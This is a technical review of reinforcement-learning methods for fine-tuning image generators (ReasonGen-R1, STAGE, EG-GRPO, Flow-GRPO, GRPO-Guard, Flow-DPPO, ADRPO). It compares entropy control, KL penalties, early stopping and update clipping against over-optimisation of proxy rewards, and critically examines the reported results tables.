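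A longer run with PickScore as the reward gave similar results. After 1,400 steps, the score was 22.42 with noise and 22.32 without. Sheng and colleagues report that the gap between the samplers shrinks during training, which is true for the three measures that training did not use. For ImageReward, the gap fell from 0.160 to 0.020. For PickScore, it rose from 0.115 to 0.178, then fell to 0.090. The original model already had a gap on all four measures, so training did not create it. Soon after step 1,400, the reward collapsed under both samplers, and the deterministic one did worse.

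The direction of the gap also depends on the method. Sheng and colleagues trained FLUX.1 with MixGRPO, which adds noise to only some of the steps, and found that the deterministic sampler scored higher than the mixed one. They recommend high noise in training and none afterwards. The evidence that η = 1.2 is better than 1.0 is fairly weak. The higher value gave a clear gain with ImageReward as the reward, but with PickScore the differences were small and the best setting depended on the measure.

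These experiments compare scores, which don't measure variety. With a deterministic sampler, the finished model's variety depends on whether its learned velocities lead different starting noise to different pictures. Noise during training does not guarantee this. Flow-GRPO's PickScore run without a KL penalty lost its variety even though it trained at a = 0.7.

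## 2025 to 2026: entropy control in generators that build images from tokens

An autoregressive generator builds an image one token at a time. Each token stands for an entry in a codebook of small visual patterns. LlamaGen, an open autoregressive generator, has 16,384 entries in its codebook and builds a 256 × 256 image from 256 tokens, from the top left to the bottom right. At each position, the network uses the prompt and the tokens so far to compute a probability for every entry. The sampler then draws one entry at random according to these probabilities. A decoder turns the finished sequence into pixels.

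Policy entropy at position t is the entropy of that table, Hₜ = −Σ p(v)·log p(v), summed over all codebook entries v. With a codebook of only four entries, a sharp table and a flat one would give:

- 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01: H = 0.17
- 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25: H = 1.39

Papers usually report the average over all positions.

Unlike the fixed-width steps of a diffusion or flow model, this table can become sharper or flatter during training. Suppose an update changes the network's raw score for each token (its logit) by Δz(v). For small changes,

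ΔH ≈ −Cov( log p(v), Δz(v) )

where the covariance weights each token by its probability. Reinforcing a token that was already likely lowers entropy, and reinforcing an unlikely one raises it. Discouraging a token has the opposite effect, so reward training can push entropy either way.

Yu, Li and Wu (2026) tested this formula on language models in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*. Excluding a failed run, it correctly gave the direction of 95.5% of the entropy changes between saved versions of a model. Predicting entropy changes from the rewards is harder. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found only weak correlations between entropy changes and covariances calculated from the advantages, perhaps because the theory assumes a simpler optimiser than the one used in practice.

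Entropy also depends on what the picture contains. Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Better & Faster Autoregressive Image Generation*, found low entropy in plain areas and high entropy in objects and textures. They varied how randomly LlamaGen sampled tokens at different levels of entropy. More randomness improved image quality where entropy was below 2, and less randomness improved the match to the prompt where entropy was above 5.

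### ReasonGen-R1: a weight that adjusts itself

In *ReasonGen-R1*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) report that entropy can either vanish or explode during training. They first used 200,000 captioned images to teach Janus-Pro-7B, an open model that generates text and images, to write a description of a picture before drawing it. They then trained it for 300 steps with GRPO and no KL penalty. For the reward, a vision-language model judged, yes or no, whether the picture matched the prompt.

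Without an entropy term, entropy rose rapidly after 100 steps and performance got worse. With a fixed entropy penalty weighted at 0.002, entropy fell continuously. By step 80 it was so low that the images lost variety and the reward dropped sharply.

Their solution adds w·H to the objective and adjusts the weight w during training. Leaving aside details of how the paper parameterises w, the update is

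w ← w + η·(H_target − H)

where η is a small step size. When entropy is below the target, w rises and the term becomes a stronger bonus. When entropy is above the target, w falls and can become negative, which turns the bonus into a penalty. The idea comes from soft actor-critic, an algorithm common in robotics, but that algorithm keeps the weight positive and so can only encourage randomness.

Zhang and colleagues set separate entropy targets for image tokens (7.0) and text tokens (2.0), based on the averages they measured before reward training. An entropy of 7.0 is equivalent to choosing among about 1,100 equally likely tokens, and 2.0 to choosing among about seven.

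The model scored 0.86 on GenEval with the adaptive term and 0.72 without it. The original Janus-Pro scored 0.80, and the model scored 0.57 after learning to write descriptions but before reward training. The researchers kept the checkpoint with the highest validation reward from each reinforcement learning run, so the unregularised model scored lower even with early stopping.

The evidence that entropy explodes is stronger than the evidence that it vanishes, because entropy vanished only in the run with a fixed penalty that pushed it down. The runs had no KL penalty, so it is unclear whether an ordinary one would have prevented the explosion.

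### STAGE: staying near the reference model's entropy

Ma, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *STAGE*, first changed Janus-Pro's entropy without training it, by varying the sampling temperature, a number that divides every logit before the model computes its probabilities. In the four-entry example, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 increases the sharp table's entropy from 0.17 to 0.80. High temperatures damaged the structure of the pictures and lowered GenEval scores. Very low temperatures made the pictures less rich and lowered HPS and ImageReward scores.

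The effect of training on entropy depended on the reward. Entropy fell steadily with the OCR reward and with a reward that combined HPS, an object detector and a model that answers questions about the picture. With GenEval, entropy fluctuated and the KL divergence from the reference model grew quickly. Ma and colleagues explain that GenEval often gives very different pictures the same score, so it provides no consistent direction for changing the probabilities.

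They therefore added an entropy reward:

R_ent = 1 / (1 + (H_ref − H)²)

Here H and H_ref are the average token entropies of the current model and the reference model, measured on the same image. The reward is highest when the two are equal. It has a weight of 0.4 and goes only to the top-scoring image in each group, or to all the top-scoring images if several tie.

This discourages entropy above the reference level as well as below it, so it is not an entropy bonus, despite its name. It also differs from a KL penalty, because a model could match the reference model's entropy while giving high probability to quite different tokens.

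The entropy reward also gives GRPO a training signal when every image in a group gets the same score. All the images then count as top-scoring and differ only in entropy, so the group trains the model on entropy alone. The advantages are full-sized however small the entropy reward's weight is.

The table shows results after training on the GenEval reward. The results in the last row also use a second technique, which weakens updates to tokens that are similar in high- and low-scoring images, such as those for a shared background.

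| Training | GenEval (7B model) | ImageReward (7B model) | GenEval (1B model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| Same, with entropy reward | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Same, with both techniques | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

With ordinary GRPO, the larger model's GenEval score rose while its ImageReward score fell, the usual sign of over-optimisation. The entropy reward recovered most of the loss in ImageReward but barely changed GenEval. Its large effect on the smaller model is harder to interpret because Ma and colleagues kept the settings they had chosen for the larger model. Better settings might have prevented the smaller model's collapse without an entropy reward.

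Another experiment suggests that the entropy reward and the KL penalty partly overlap in their effects. GenEval stayed at 0.87 with the KL penalty switched off for groups with tied scores and the entropy reward kept. It was 0.86 with only the entropy reward removed, and 0.81 with both removed. ImageReward did not follow this pattern, and was 0.76 with both removed.

The researchers also tried adding the squared entropy difference directly to the loss. Entropy still rose late in training, no matter how small they made the term's weight. They suspect the term pulls the model away from its best images because it applies equally to every image. Giving the entropy reward to every image also made training less stable.

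### EG-GRPO: treating uncertain tokens differently

Song, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *From Broad Exploration to Stable Synthesis*, studied T2I-R1, a version of Janus-Pro already trained with GRPO that writes a plan before generating an image. They generated several images for each prompt and plan. Average reward was lower when average image-token entropy was higher. It was also lower when entropy varied more between the images, and the link between high entropy and low reward was stronger in those cases.

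Their method, EG-GRPO (entropy-guided GRPO), ranks the tokens in each sequence by entropy, with separate rankings for text and image tokens:

- The least uncertain 20% get no reward-driven update, so only the KL penalty acts on them.
- The next 30% get the usual GRPO update.
- The most uncertain 50% get the usual advantage plus a bonus proportional to their entropy.

The bonus, about 0.4 times a typical advantage, is meant to make up for the updates that the confident tokens no longer get.

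On T2I-CompBench, which tests whether objects have the requested attributes, EG-GRPO scored 84.1 for colour, 60.9 for shape and 77.4 for texture. T2I-R1 scored 82.6, 58.7 and 76.9. After 800 steps, the training reward was 2.21 with EG-GRPO and 2.13 with ordinary GRPO.

These gains are small, and the ablations make them harder to trust. Applying the method only to text tokens gave 81.3 for colour, and applying it only to image tokens gave 79.3, both worse than not using it. Song and colleagues attribute this to an imbalance between text and images, but differences between training runs could also explain it. Their scores for training without entropy guidance come from the publicly released T2I-R1 model, so other differences in training may have affected the comparison. They never tested the bonus separately from the rule that protects confident tokens.

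### Why give uncertain tokens a bonus?

A correlation across images between high entropy and low reward does not show what would happen if training changed the entropy, so it is not enough to rule out a bonus for uncertain tokens. An unusual prompt could make the model less certain and also be harder to draw. Detailed pictures contain more uncertain tokens than plain ones and offer more chances for error. The temperature experiments are better evidence that entropy itself matters, because they changed it directly. They found that too little entropy can also hurt, but they measured only its effect on sampling from a fixed model, not on learning.

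EG-GRPO treats the measured entropy as a fixed number when it calculates the update. The gradient therefore contains no term for raising entropy, so the bonus does not reward the model for becoming more uncertain. *EPO* (2025), a paper on language-model agents, makes the same point about a similar bonus.

What remains is an extra push towards whichever token the sampler drew. If the bonus at a position is b, its average effect over all the tokens that the sampler could have drawn is

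Σ p(v)·b·∇log p(v) = b·∇Σ p(v) = 0

because the probabilities always add up to one. The cancellation is not quite exact in EG-GRPO, since later tokens affect which positions rank as uncertain. Song and colleagues argue that the bonus lowers entropy by strengthening updates towards tokens in good images and weakening updates away from tokens in bad ones. That describes individual updates correctly, but the average effect on the gradient is close to zero. Any real effect would have to come mostly from the randomness of small samples and from the size of the steps. The protection of confident tokens could explain the gains just as well.

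EG-GRPO's image tokens had lower and less variable entropy than T2I-R1's, but the finished images were about equally varied. On images of similar quality, the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct images a set contains, was 2.593 for EG-GRPO and 2.592 for T2I-R1.

*Reasoning with Exploration* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of bonus on a language model. With a bonus that treats entropy as fixed, entropy after 2,000 steps was 0.17, compared with 0.34 under ordinary GRPO. A true entropy bonus raised entropy during training, with a spike after step 1,500. The paper's fixed-entropy bonus could not exceed half the size of the advantage, so it partly depended on the score and did not cancel out, whereas EG-GRPO's nearly does.

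*Policy-based Tuning of Autoregressive Image Models with Instance- and Distribution-Level Rewards* (Baran, Kandemir and Cinbis, 2026) provides the best test of a true entropy bonus in an image generator. They trained LlamaGen on three rewards: CLIP score, HPSv2, and a measure of how much each image helps the overall output resemble real photographs. Their bonus also strengthens when entropy falls below a target, but unlike ReasonGen-R1's, it never becomes a penalty. Token entropy and the combined CLIP and HPSv2 reward both rose during training.

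They then varied the weight of the bonus. FID (Fréchet Inception Distance) measures how far the generated images as a whole are from real ones, so lower is better. The Inception Score is higher when a classifier recognises individual images confidently and the set covers many classes.

| Entropy weight | FID | Inception Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.96 | 228.8 |
| 0.0004 | 4.89 | 224.2 |
| 0.004 | 3.83 | 215.9 |

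The bonus improved FID, which measures how close the overall output is to real photographs, but lowered the Inception Score. Training used a version of FID as a reward, so that improvement is weaker evidence than a gain on an independent measure. The KL penalty mattered more, since removing it while keeping the bonus worsened FID from 3.83 to 10.14.

Yu and colleagues found the same difference between individual samples and training methods in language models. In all 12 trained models they compared, wrong answers had higher token entropy than correct ones. But across six training methods, those that preserved more entropy were not consistently more accurate. One method drove entropy almost to zero early in training, and the larger model trained with it still solved 71% of a standard set of mathematics problems.

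## 2025 to 2026: does a KL penalty do more than stopping early

When Baran and colleagues removed the KL penalty from LlamaGen's training, the generated pictures as a whole became much less like real photographs. But they compared finished runs, and an earlier checkpoint of the unpenalised run might have done as well as the penalised one. Gao and colleagues had found that in language models, a penalty gave no higher gold score than stopping at the right moment. Researchers have since reported conflicting results for image generators.

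A KL penalty slows training and requires the reference model's prediction at every step. If early stopping works just as well, a developer can avoid both problems. Both methods still require an independent measure of quality, because the developer has to choose the stopping point or the penalty weight β.

### An ideal case where the two are identical

Suppose a developer uses no reference model and only keeps each update small. If pₖ is the policy after k updates, the next policy maximises

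E[r] − (1/η)·KL(p‖pₖ)

where η sets the size of an update. This is the penalised objective with pₖ in place of the reference model and 1/η in place of β, so the solution has the same form:

pₖ₊₁(x) = pₖ(x)·exp(η·r(x)) / Z

Starting from p_ref, k such updates multiply each picture's original probability by exp(kη·r(x)), apart from a normalising constant. The result is exactly the best policy under a KL penalty with β = 1/(kη). In the invented example with plain pictures, better pictures and an overrated artefact, a run with η = 0.1 reaches the β = 1 policy after 10 updates and the over-optimised β = 0.25 policy after 40. Its true value is highest after 16 updates, and stopping there gives nearly the same generator as the best possible penalty.

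Real training differs because a network can't adjust each picture's probability separately and learns from a limited number of samples. McAllister and colleagues argue that noisy updates also change aspects of the picture that the reward doesn't measure. Stopping early leaves in place all the drift built up by then, while a penalty keeps reducing it without lowering the reward. In theory, then, a penalty should beat early stopping when the damage is a by-product of training, but should help less when the damage itself raises the score.

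### Flow-GRPO's evidence for the penalty

At each denoising step, Liu and colleagues penalise the KL divergence from the reference model, which by the formula given earlier is proportional to ((1 − t)/t)·‖v − v_ref‖². For steps of equal length and the same change in velocity, the penalty is therefore 81 times as large at t = 0.1, where the sampler fills in detail, as at t = 0.9, where the composition takes shape. The penalty is thus weakest in the early steps, which Jena and colleagues had argued need the most protection if compositions are to stay varied.

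Liu and colleagues chose β to keep the divergence small and nearly constant during training, using 0.004 for GenEval and OCR and 0.001 for PickScore. The table compares the finished models, with the three quality measures taken on DrawBench prompts.

| Training reward | KL penalty | Score on that reward | DeQA | Aesthetic score | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | GenEval 0.63, OCR 0.59, PickScore 21.72 | 4.07 | 5.39 | 0.87 |
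| GenEval | No | 0.95 | 2.77 | 4.93 | 0.44 |
| GenEval | Yes | 0.95 | 4.01 | 5.25 | 1.03 |
| OCR | No | 0.93 | 3.66 | 5.13 | 0.58 |
| OCR | Yes | 0.92 | 4.06 | 5.32 | 0.95 |
| PickScore | No | 23.41 | 4.16 | 6.15 | 1.24 |
| PickScore | Yes | 23.31 | 4.22 | 5.92 | 1.28 |

With GenEval as the reward, the models trained with and without a KL penalty both scored 0.95, but the penalised model kept nearly all of its image quality. If the penalty only slowed training, two models with the same score should have lost the same amount of quality. Liu and colleagues conclude that a KL penalty is "not empirically equivalent to early stopping", and that a suitable penalty gives the same reward with better images but requires longer training.

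The GenEval result is less conclusive than it looks because 0.95 is close to the maximum score of 1. An unpenalised run could reach 0.95 quickly and then keep deteriorating while its score barely changed. A fair test would compare the penalised model with the checkpoint at which the unpenalised run first reached 0.95, but the table includes only the finished models. The OCR runs have the same problem.

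PickScore has no such ceiling, and the penalty made little difference to measured quality when models were trained on it. DeQA and ImageReward were slightly higher with the penalty, and the aesthetic score was lower. However, the variety of images collapsed without the penalty but survived with it. This is the better evidence that the penalty is useful, although it consists of sample images rather than a measurement. The penalised model also stopped at a slightly lower PickScore, and it is unclear how varied the unpenalised model's images were when it passed that score.

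Liu and colleagues add that some prompts still produced reward hacking with the penalty in place.

### The opposite claim

Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026) report in *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* that a KL penalty mainly changes how long over-optimisation takes. They train Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 3.5 Medium using PPO and a critic that scores partly denoised images, which lets them assign credit to each denoising step separately.

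Their generators over-optimised in ways that depended on the reward. Models trained on human-preference rewards relied on a few styles, colours and visual templates. Rule-based rewards did more damage, often early in training. With GenEval, for example, the generator drew the right objects but simplified the background or left it out. Liang and colleagues report that a KL penalty slowed the rise in reward, but that penalised and unpenalised runs showed "qualitatively similar hacking behavior" once they reached similar rewards.

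Comparing runs at similar rewards is the right test, but the paper reports no measurements to support the claim. It gives no penalty weight, no training curve, no quality score and no sample picture from a penalised run. The finding is based on the researchers' inspection of their own images, and readers cannot tell how strong the penalty was or how similar the pictures were. Flow-GRPO's table, despite its problems, is much stronger evidence.

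The penalty might also have been less useful because Liang and colleagues switched off classifier-free guidance, the technique that exaggerates the effect of the prompt. Without it, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium scored only 0.20 on GenEval before training, compared with 0.63 in Flow-GRPO's experiments, so a penalty that pulled the generator back towards its starting point had less quality to preserve. The critic might have made the updates less noisy too, leaving less accidental drift for a penalty to correct. If so, both papers could be right about their own training methods.

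Liang and colleagues recommend training on several rewards together, and still consider early stopping an important safeguard.

### Comparing models at equal reward

After the same number of updates, a penalised model has usually gained less reward than an unpenalised one, so its pictures may look better only because it has changed less during training. Comparing the models at equal KL is also unreliable, as Gao and colleagues warned.

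Developers want the best pictures for a given score, so it makes sense to compare penalised and unpenalised runs at equal reward. If variety or quality is plotted against reward for every checkpoint of an unpenalised run, early stopping means choosing a point on that curve. A penalty does more than early stopping only if it produces points above the curve.

Neupane, Adhikari and colleagues (2026), in *iADD*, set out to make this kind of comparison. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 with the CLIP score as the reward. Their own method, iADD, normally has no KL penalty and tries to preserve variety in two other ways:

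- It begins by updating only 5 of the 20 denoising steps and adds more in stages.
- While generating training images, it estimates the reward of half-finished pictures, drops the least promising and makes several continuations of the best.

In a separate experiment, they added a KL penalty to iADD and to B²-DiffuRL, an extension of DDPO, and compared both with DPOK. They say they compared diversity at a fixed CLIP score of 0.38, and CLIP scores at a fixed diversity of 1.285. The last column gives how often the model's images for difficult prompts passed a set CLIP score.

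| Method | CLIP score | Diversity | Success on difficult prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.3565 | 1.3067 | not given |
| DPOK | 0.3582 | 1.2855 | 28.3% |
| B²-DiffuRL with KL penalty | 0.3646 | 1.2784 | 27.5% |
| iADD with KL penalty | 0.3800 | 1.3002 | 55.8% |

These numbers don't fit the description. If iADD has a diversity of 1.3002 at a score of 0.38, its score should be higher by the time its diversity has fallen to 1.285, but the table lists 0.38 there too. Each row looks more like a single checkpoint, with DPOK matched on diversity and iADD matched on score. Even so, iADD clearly did better than DPOK, which lost diversity with almost no gain in score.

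Neupane and colleagues report that iADD works better without the penalty. In their main experiment, on prompts about animals doing human activities, the unpenalised version scored 0.3830 with a diversity of 1.3035 and succeeded on 78.3% of difficult prompts. Its score and diversity were almost the same as the penalised version's, but its success rate was much higher. This suggests that the penalty made it harder to learn to produce pictures that the original model rarely made, as the formula for the best penalised policy predicts.

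We can conclude little from this about a KL penalty on ordinary training, because the table has no DDPO or B²-DiffuRL run without a penalty at the same score. The table also omits the value of β. A penalty might add nothing to a method that already protects variety but still help other methods.

The diversity measure is another weakness. Neupane and colleagues computed a version of the Inception Score from CLIP embeddings, pooling 1,080 images from 45 prompts. A generator that drew one fixed picture for each prompt could score well, because the 45 pictures would differ from each other. They measured differences between images for the same prompt in another experiment, but not for the penalised models. Forty people compared iADD's pictures with those of three other models and chose iADD's more often than DDPO's or B²-DiffuRL's, but none of these models had a KL penalty.

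The paper gives good reason to think that developers can do better than early stopping. At similar rewards, DDPO kept more diversity when it updated any five denoising steps than when it updated all 20, so models with the same score can differ in variety depending on how they were trained. However, the full iADD method needed 7.4 GPU-hours to reach a CLIP score of 0.388, compared with 2.6 for DDPO.

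### A limit on each update

GRPO's limit on the size of each update also restrains training, but it has no fixed reference point, so small changes can add up quickly. The KL divergence between two Gaussian steps grows with the square of the distance between their means. If 100 updates all shift the mean by the same amount in the same direction, the KL from the reference model is 10,000 times the KL of a single update.

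GRPO takes its limit from PPO. Let r now stand for the ratio between a step's probability under the new weights and under the old ones, A for the image's advantage and c for the permitted range. For each step, training maximises

min( r·A, clip(r, 1 − c, 1 + c)·A )

where clip replaces a ratio outside the range with the nearest limit. If the image was good, so that A is positive, the objective stops rising once r passes 1 + c, and that step has no further effect on the weights. If the image was bad, the same happens once r falls below 1 − c. The upper limit therefore keeps training from reinforcing high-scoring images too strongly, which is the main concern in over-optimisation.

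*GRPO-Guard* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the upper limit does not work in flow models. None of Flow-GRPO's measured ratios exceeded it. Many fell below the lower limit, but only at the last denoising step recorded. The limits therefore did not restrict how strongly training could reinforce good images, and only partly restricted how strongly it could suppress bad ones.

Ping, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Flow-DPPO*, explain where the imbalance comes from. If D is the KL divergence between the old and new versions of a Gaussian step, then

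log r = √(2D)·z − D

where z is a standard normal random number that depends on the noise the sampler drew. The average of log r is −D, so ratios tend to fall below one. With D = 0.5 and limits of 0.8 and 1.2, about 61% of ratios fall below the lower limit and 25% exceed the upper one.

That is lopsided, but 25% is far from zero. Flow-GRPO's tiny range of c = 0.0001 may explain the rest, because it suggests that the code averages log r over all the numbers in the latent. A 512-pixel image in Stable Diffusion 3.5 has about 65,000 of them, so √(2D)·z − D would have to exceed about 6.5 to reach the upper limit. For any D, that requires z to be at least 3.6, which happens less than once in 6,000 draws. The lower limit is much easier to reach, and half of all ratios fall below it once D is about 6.5.

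GRPO-Guard normalises the ratios at each denoising step so that they centre on one. The ratios then crossed the upper and lower limits about equally often, and at every step. Wang and colleagues judged the images by a "gold score" that combines HPSv2, ImageReward and UnifiedReward, another model of human preferences. They also asked people to compare 100 pairs of images from the GenEval and OCR tasks. The raters clearly preferred GRPO-Guard to the existing methods for image quality and overall quality.

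On Stable Diffusion 3.5, the runs differed in learning rate as well as in the fix. GRPO-Guard used 0.0001, a third of Flow-GRPO's rate, and smaller updates might have preserved quality by themselves. People rated only models trained without a KL penalty, so the ratings can't show whether a working limit is better than a penalty.

Wang and colleagues compared the two on the OCR task, with a KL weight of 0.04. The penalty slowed Flow-GRPO substantially. GRPO-Guard learned faster and reached a higher gold score, even with the same penalty. But Liu and colleagues had used a tenth of that weight, 0.004, for this task, so Flow-GRPO probably had a much stronger penalty than it needed. The experiment shows that the two restraints can work together, but not that a limit on each update is better than a well-tuned penalty.

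### Measuring each update exactly

Ping and colleagues measure distance with D instead of the ratio, because the ratio depends so much on random noise. Training already computes the old and new means of each step, so D takes no extra computation. Their method, Flow-DPPO, drops a step's contribution to the update only if D exceeds a threshold and the contribution would push the policy further from its previous version. Without the second condition, steps over the threshold couldn't move back below it, and training collapsed.

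Their results on FLUX.2-klein-base-9B, a 9-billion-parameter flow model, nearly allow a comparison at equal reward. All three methods were trained only on GenEval2. The PickScore and HPSv2 scores were measured on a different kind of prompt.

| Method | GenEval2 (%) | PickScore | HPSv2 | KL from original model (×0.001) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 25.4 | 20.05 | 0.230 | 0 |
| Flow-GRPO | 84.5 | 20.84 | 0.280 | 0.77 |
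| GRPO-Guard | 82.8 | 18.45 | 0.167 | 1.07 |
| Flow-DPPO | 85.1 | 21.27 | 0.285 | 0.17 |

GenEval2 scores differ by less than three points, but on the other two measures GRPO-Guard's model is much worse than the original and Flow-DPPO's is better. Flow-DPPO's model also stayed closest to the original. Limiting each update can evidently reduce the total distance from the original model in practice, though it can't guarantee this.

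The table also gives reason to doubt that GRPO-Guard works for all models. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, it scored 85.8% on GenEval2, against 56.6% for Flow-GRPO, and had a higher PickScore on the other prompts. On FLUX.2, it did worse than Flow-GRPO on every measure in the table. Ping and colleagues ran every method at a learning rate of 0.0003, which is higher than Wang and colleagues chose for GRPO-Guard and may have contributed to the damage.

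Ping and colleagues also tested a KL penalty towards the original FLUX.2 model at three values of β, this time training on GenEval2, CLIP, PickScore and HPSv2 together. A moderate weight of β = 0.001 restrained PickScore and HPSv2 early in training, when the researchers believe the model was exploiting them. GenEval2 finished higher than without the penalty, and no other reward finished lower.

A penalty that only slowed training should not raise the final score, so the higher score is some evidence that the penalty changed the course of training. It may have kept the easier rewards from dominating the early updates. However, all four measures were training rewards, and the sweep included no independent check on picture quality or variety, the two qualities in dispute.

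### What would decide the matter

A decisive experiment would train one generator by one method with β = 0 and with several positive values of β, repeating each run with different random seeds. Researchers would save checkpoints often and compare the first checkpoint from each run to reach each of several reward levels. With GenEval, most of those levels should be well below 0.95, because images can get worse unnoticed once the score is near its maximum. People would rate the images for quality, and a separate metric would measure how much images from the same prompt vary. If the penalised and unpenalised checkpoints were equally good and equally varied at every level, the penalty would do no more than stopping early, and would use more compute.

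The unpenalised runs would also need a well-chosen learning rate and a working limit on each update, since either could reduce drift without a reference model. Repeating the experiment with and without a critic would test whether less noisy updates explain why Liang and colleagues saw no benefit. Flow-GRPO's original GenEval run could provide part of the answer if Liu and colleagues still have the checkpoint that first reached 0.95 without a penalty. A DeQA score near 4.0 for that checkpoint would favour early stopping, and one near 2.8 would favour the penalty.

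## Late 2025 onwards: penalties that change with the sample or the stage of training

Most of the experiments so far used one KL penalty weight β for every image and one reference model for the whole run. Several methods from late 2025 vary one or both. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons for doing so. First, a fixed penalty restrains images the reward model overrated no more strongly than images it judged correctly. Second, a fixed reference model becomes outdated as the generator improves. The penalty grows as the two move apart, until it cancels most of the push from the reward and learning slows.

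The best policy under a KL penalty lies at a finite distance from the reference model, and a run that reaches it should stop moving, so the slowdown is not in itself a fault. It is a problem only if more reward would still mean better pictures, which can't be judged from the proxy reward. Each new method must therefore either use some other signal to decide when to relax the penalty or rely on the proxy.

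### A distance between pictures

*Adaptive Divergence Regularized Policy Optimization for Fine-tuning Generative Models* (Fan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) introduces ADRPO, which relies on the proxy reward to set the penalty for each image. It weakens the penalty for images that score above average and strengthens it for those that score below. For flow models, it also replaces the KL divergence with the Wasserstein-2 distance, following *Online Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning of Flow Matching with Wasserstein Regularization* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2025). Jiajun Fan led both papers, while Ying Fan led *DPOK*.

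The reason for the change is cost. A flow model's usual sampler is deterministic, and finding the probability of a finished picture means tracking how much the velocity field spreads or squeezes nearby points along the whole path. Nahim, Khan and Ju (2026), in *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning*, see much of the work on training flow models online as a search for ways round this calculation. Flow-GRPO adds noise to the sampler. The Wasserstein-2 distance needs no probabilities at all:

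W₂²(p, p_ref) = min E‖x − y‖²

The minimum runs over all ways of pairing pictures x from the trained model with pictures y from the reference model. Any particular pairing gives an upper limit, and an easy one is to start both models from the same noise. The two finished pictures then differ only because the velocities differed along the way. If L limits how quickly the reference velocity changes between nearby noisy images, then

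W₂²(p, p_ref) ≤ e^(2L)·∫ E‖v − v_ref‖² dt

Training therefore penalises the squared difference between the two velocities, which is almost what Flow-GRPO already does. The main difference is that Flow-GRPO's KL penalty is strongest in the late steps that fill in detail, while the Wasserstein version weights all steps equally.

In principle, Wasserstein and KL penalties guard against different errors. Under an exact Wasserstein penalty, each reference picture y moves to whichever picture x maximises r(x) − β‖x − y‖². This helps preserve variety, because the penalty grows as a picture moves further towards a high-reward picture that others are also moving towards. However, the penalty does not depend on how rare x was in the reference model. A faint pattern that wrongly raises the reward incurs only a small Wasserstein penalty, since it lies a short distance from an ordinary picture, whereas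 the KL penalty would be large if the reference model never draws that pattern.

### How ADRPO sets the weight

ADRPO takes a finished image, mixes it with fresh noise and minimises

A·‖v − u‖² + (β₀ − A)·‖v − v_ref‖²

Here u is the velocity that leads back to that image. The advantage A is the image's reward minus the average for its prompt, clipped between −1 and 1. With β₀ = 1, as in the image experiments, the penalty weight is 0 for the best images, 1 for average ones and 2 for the worst.

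Completing the square gives a simpler description. The two coefficients always add up to β₀, so apart from a constant the loss is β₀·‖v − v*‖², where

v* = v_ref + (A/β₀)·(u − v_ref)

At β₀ = 1, the target for an image with A = 1 is the velocity that reproduces it. For an average image, the target is the reference model's velocity. For an image with A = −1, the target is as far from the reference velocity as the velocity that reproduces the image, but in the opposite direction.

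With a constant penalty weight, the factor A/β₀ would become A/(β₀ + A). If β₀ = 1 and A = −0.9, the target would then lie nine times as far from the reference velocity as the image's own velocity does. With A = −1 there would be no target, and training would keep pushing the model's velocity away from the image's without limit. ADRPO's changing weight therefore removes an instability that negative advantages create, and some of its benefit may come from this, whether or not penalising good images less also helps.

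How much the weight varies also depends on the reward's units. Fan and colleagues used the CLIP score, which is about 30 in their results. On that scale, a score one point above the average removes the penalty, and a score one point below doubles it. If training used the same scores as fractions, near 0.3, the weight would stay close to 1.

### ADRPO against a fixed weight

Fan and colleagues trained the 2-billion-parameter Stable Diffusion 3. ORW-CFM-W2, the method from the earlier Wasserstein paper, uses a fixed penalty weight. Diversity is the average distance between the CLIP embeddings of a model's images.

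| Model | CLIP score (training reward) | Diversity | Aesthetic score | ImageReward | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 29.27 | 5.08 | 5.53 | 0.97 | 20.81 |
| With DPO | 31.30 | 4.78 | 5.82 | 1.48 | 21.31 |
| With ORW-CFM-W2 | 31.42 | 3.86 | 5.29 | 1.22 | 20.97 |
| With ADRPO | 32.97 | 5.13 | 6.27 | 1.61 | 22.78 |

ADRPO scored highest on every measure, including three that training did not use. Its diversity matches the original model's, given standard errors of about 0.5, and exceeds that of ORW-CFM-W2 by about twice the combined standard error.

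The comparison does not isolate the effect of the changing penalty weight, because the two methods also treat bad images differently. ORW-CFM-W2 multiplies each image's loss by a positive number, so it can make the model imitate a bad image less but can't push the model away from it, whereas ADRPO can. The image experiments don't include a run with ADRPO's signed advantages and a constant penalty.

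Fan and colleagues did make that comparison on a model that answers questions about audio, using GRPO with a KL penalty. The model answered 74.2% of questions correctly with a fixed penalty weight of 0.04, and 76.0% with a weight that varied between 0 and 0.08. The gap is close to the sampling error of a 1,000-question test. Halving the range of variation gave 76.1% and doubling it gave 75.7%, so the amount of adaptation made little difference.

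They also report that their model beat two larger models, FLUX.1-dev (12 billion parameters) and SANA-1.5 (4.8 billion). But they trained their model on prompts from DrawBench, their main test set, and the larger models had no such training.

### Weaker or stronger for high scores?

Images with artefacts that the reward model overrates also have a high advantage, so ADRPO relaxes the penalty on the images that cause over-optimisation. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation*, from March 2026, introduces CRD, which instead strengthens the penalty as the reward rises. It scales the raw reward to lie between 0 and 1 and multiplies β by it. Most images score low early in training, so the penalty is weak and learning is fast. The penalty tightens as scores rise, when the generator might start to exploit the reward model's flaws.

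The invented example with plain pictures (A), better pictures (B) and an overrated artefact (C) shows what is at stake. Suppose each kind has its own weight β(x), and the penalty is Σ β(x)·p(x)·log( p(x)/p_ref(x) ). The best policies are then:

| Weights for A, B, C | Share of A | Share of B | Share of C | Mean proxy reward | Mean true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 45% | 50% | 4.7% | 0.60 | 0.46 |
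| 1.5, 1, 0.5 (weaker for high scores) | 30% | 37% | 33% | 1.02 | 0.04 |
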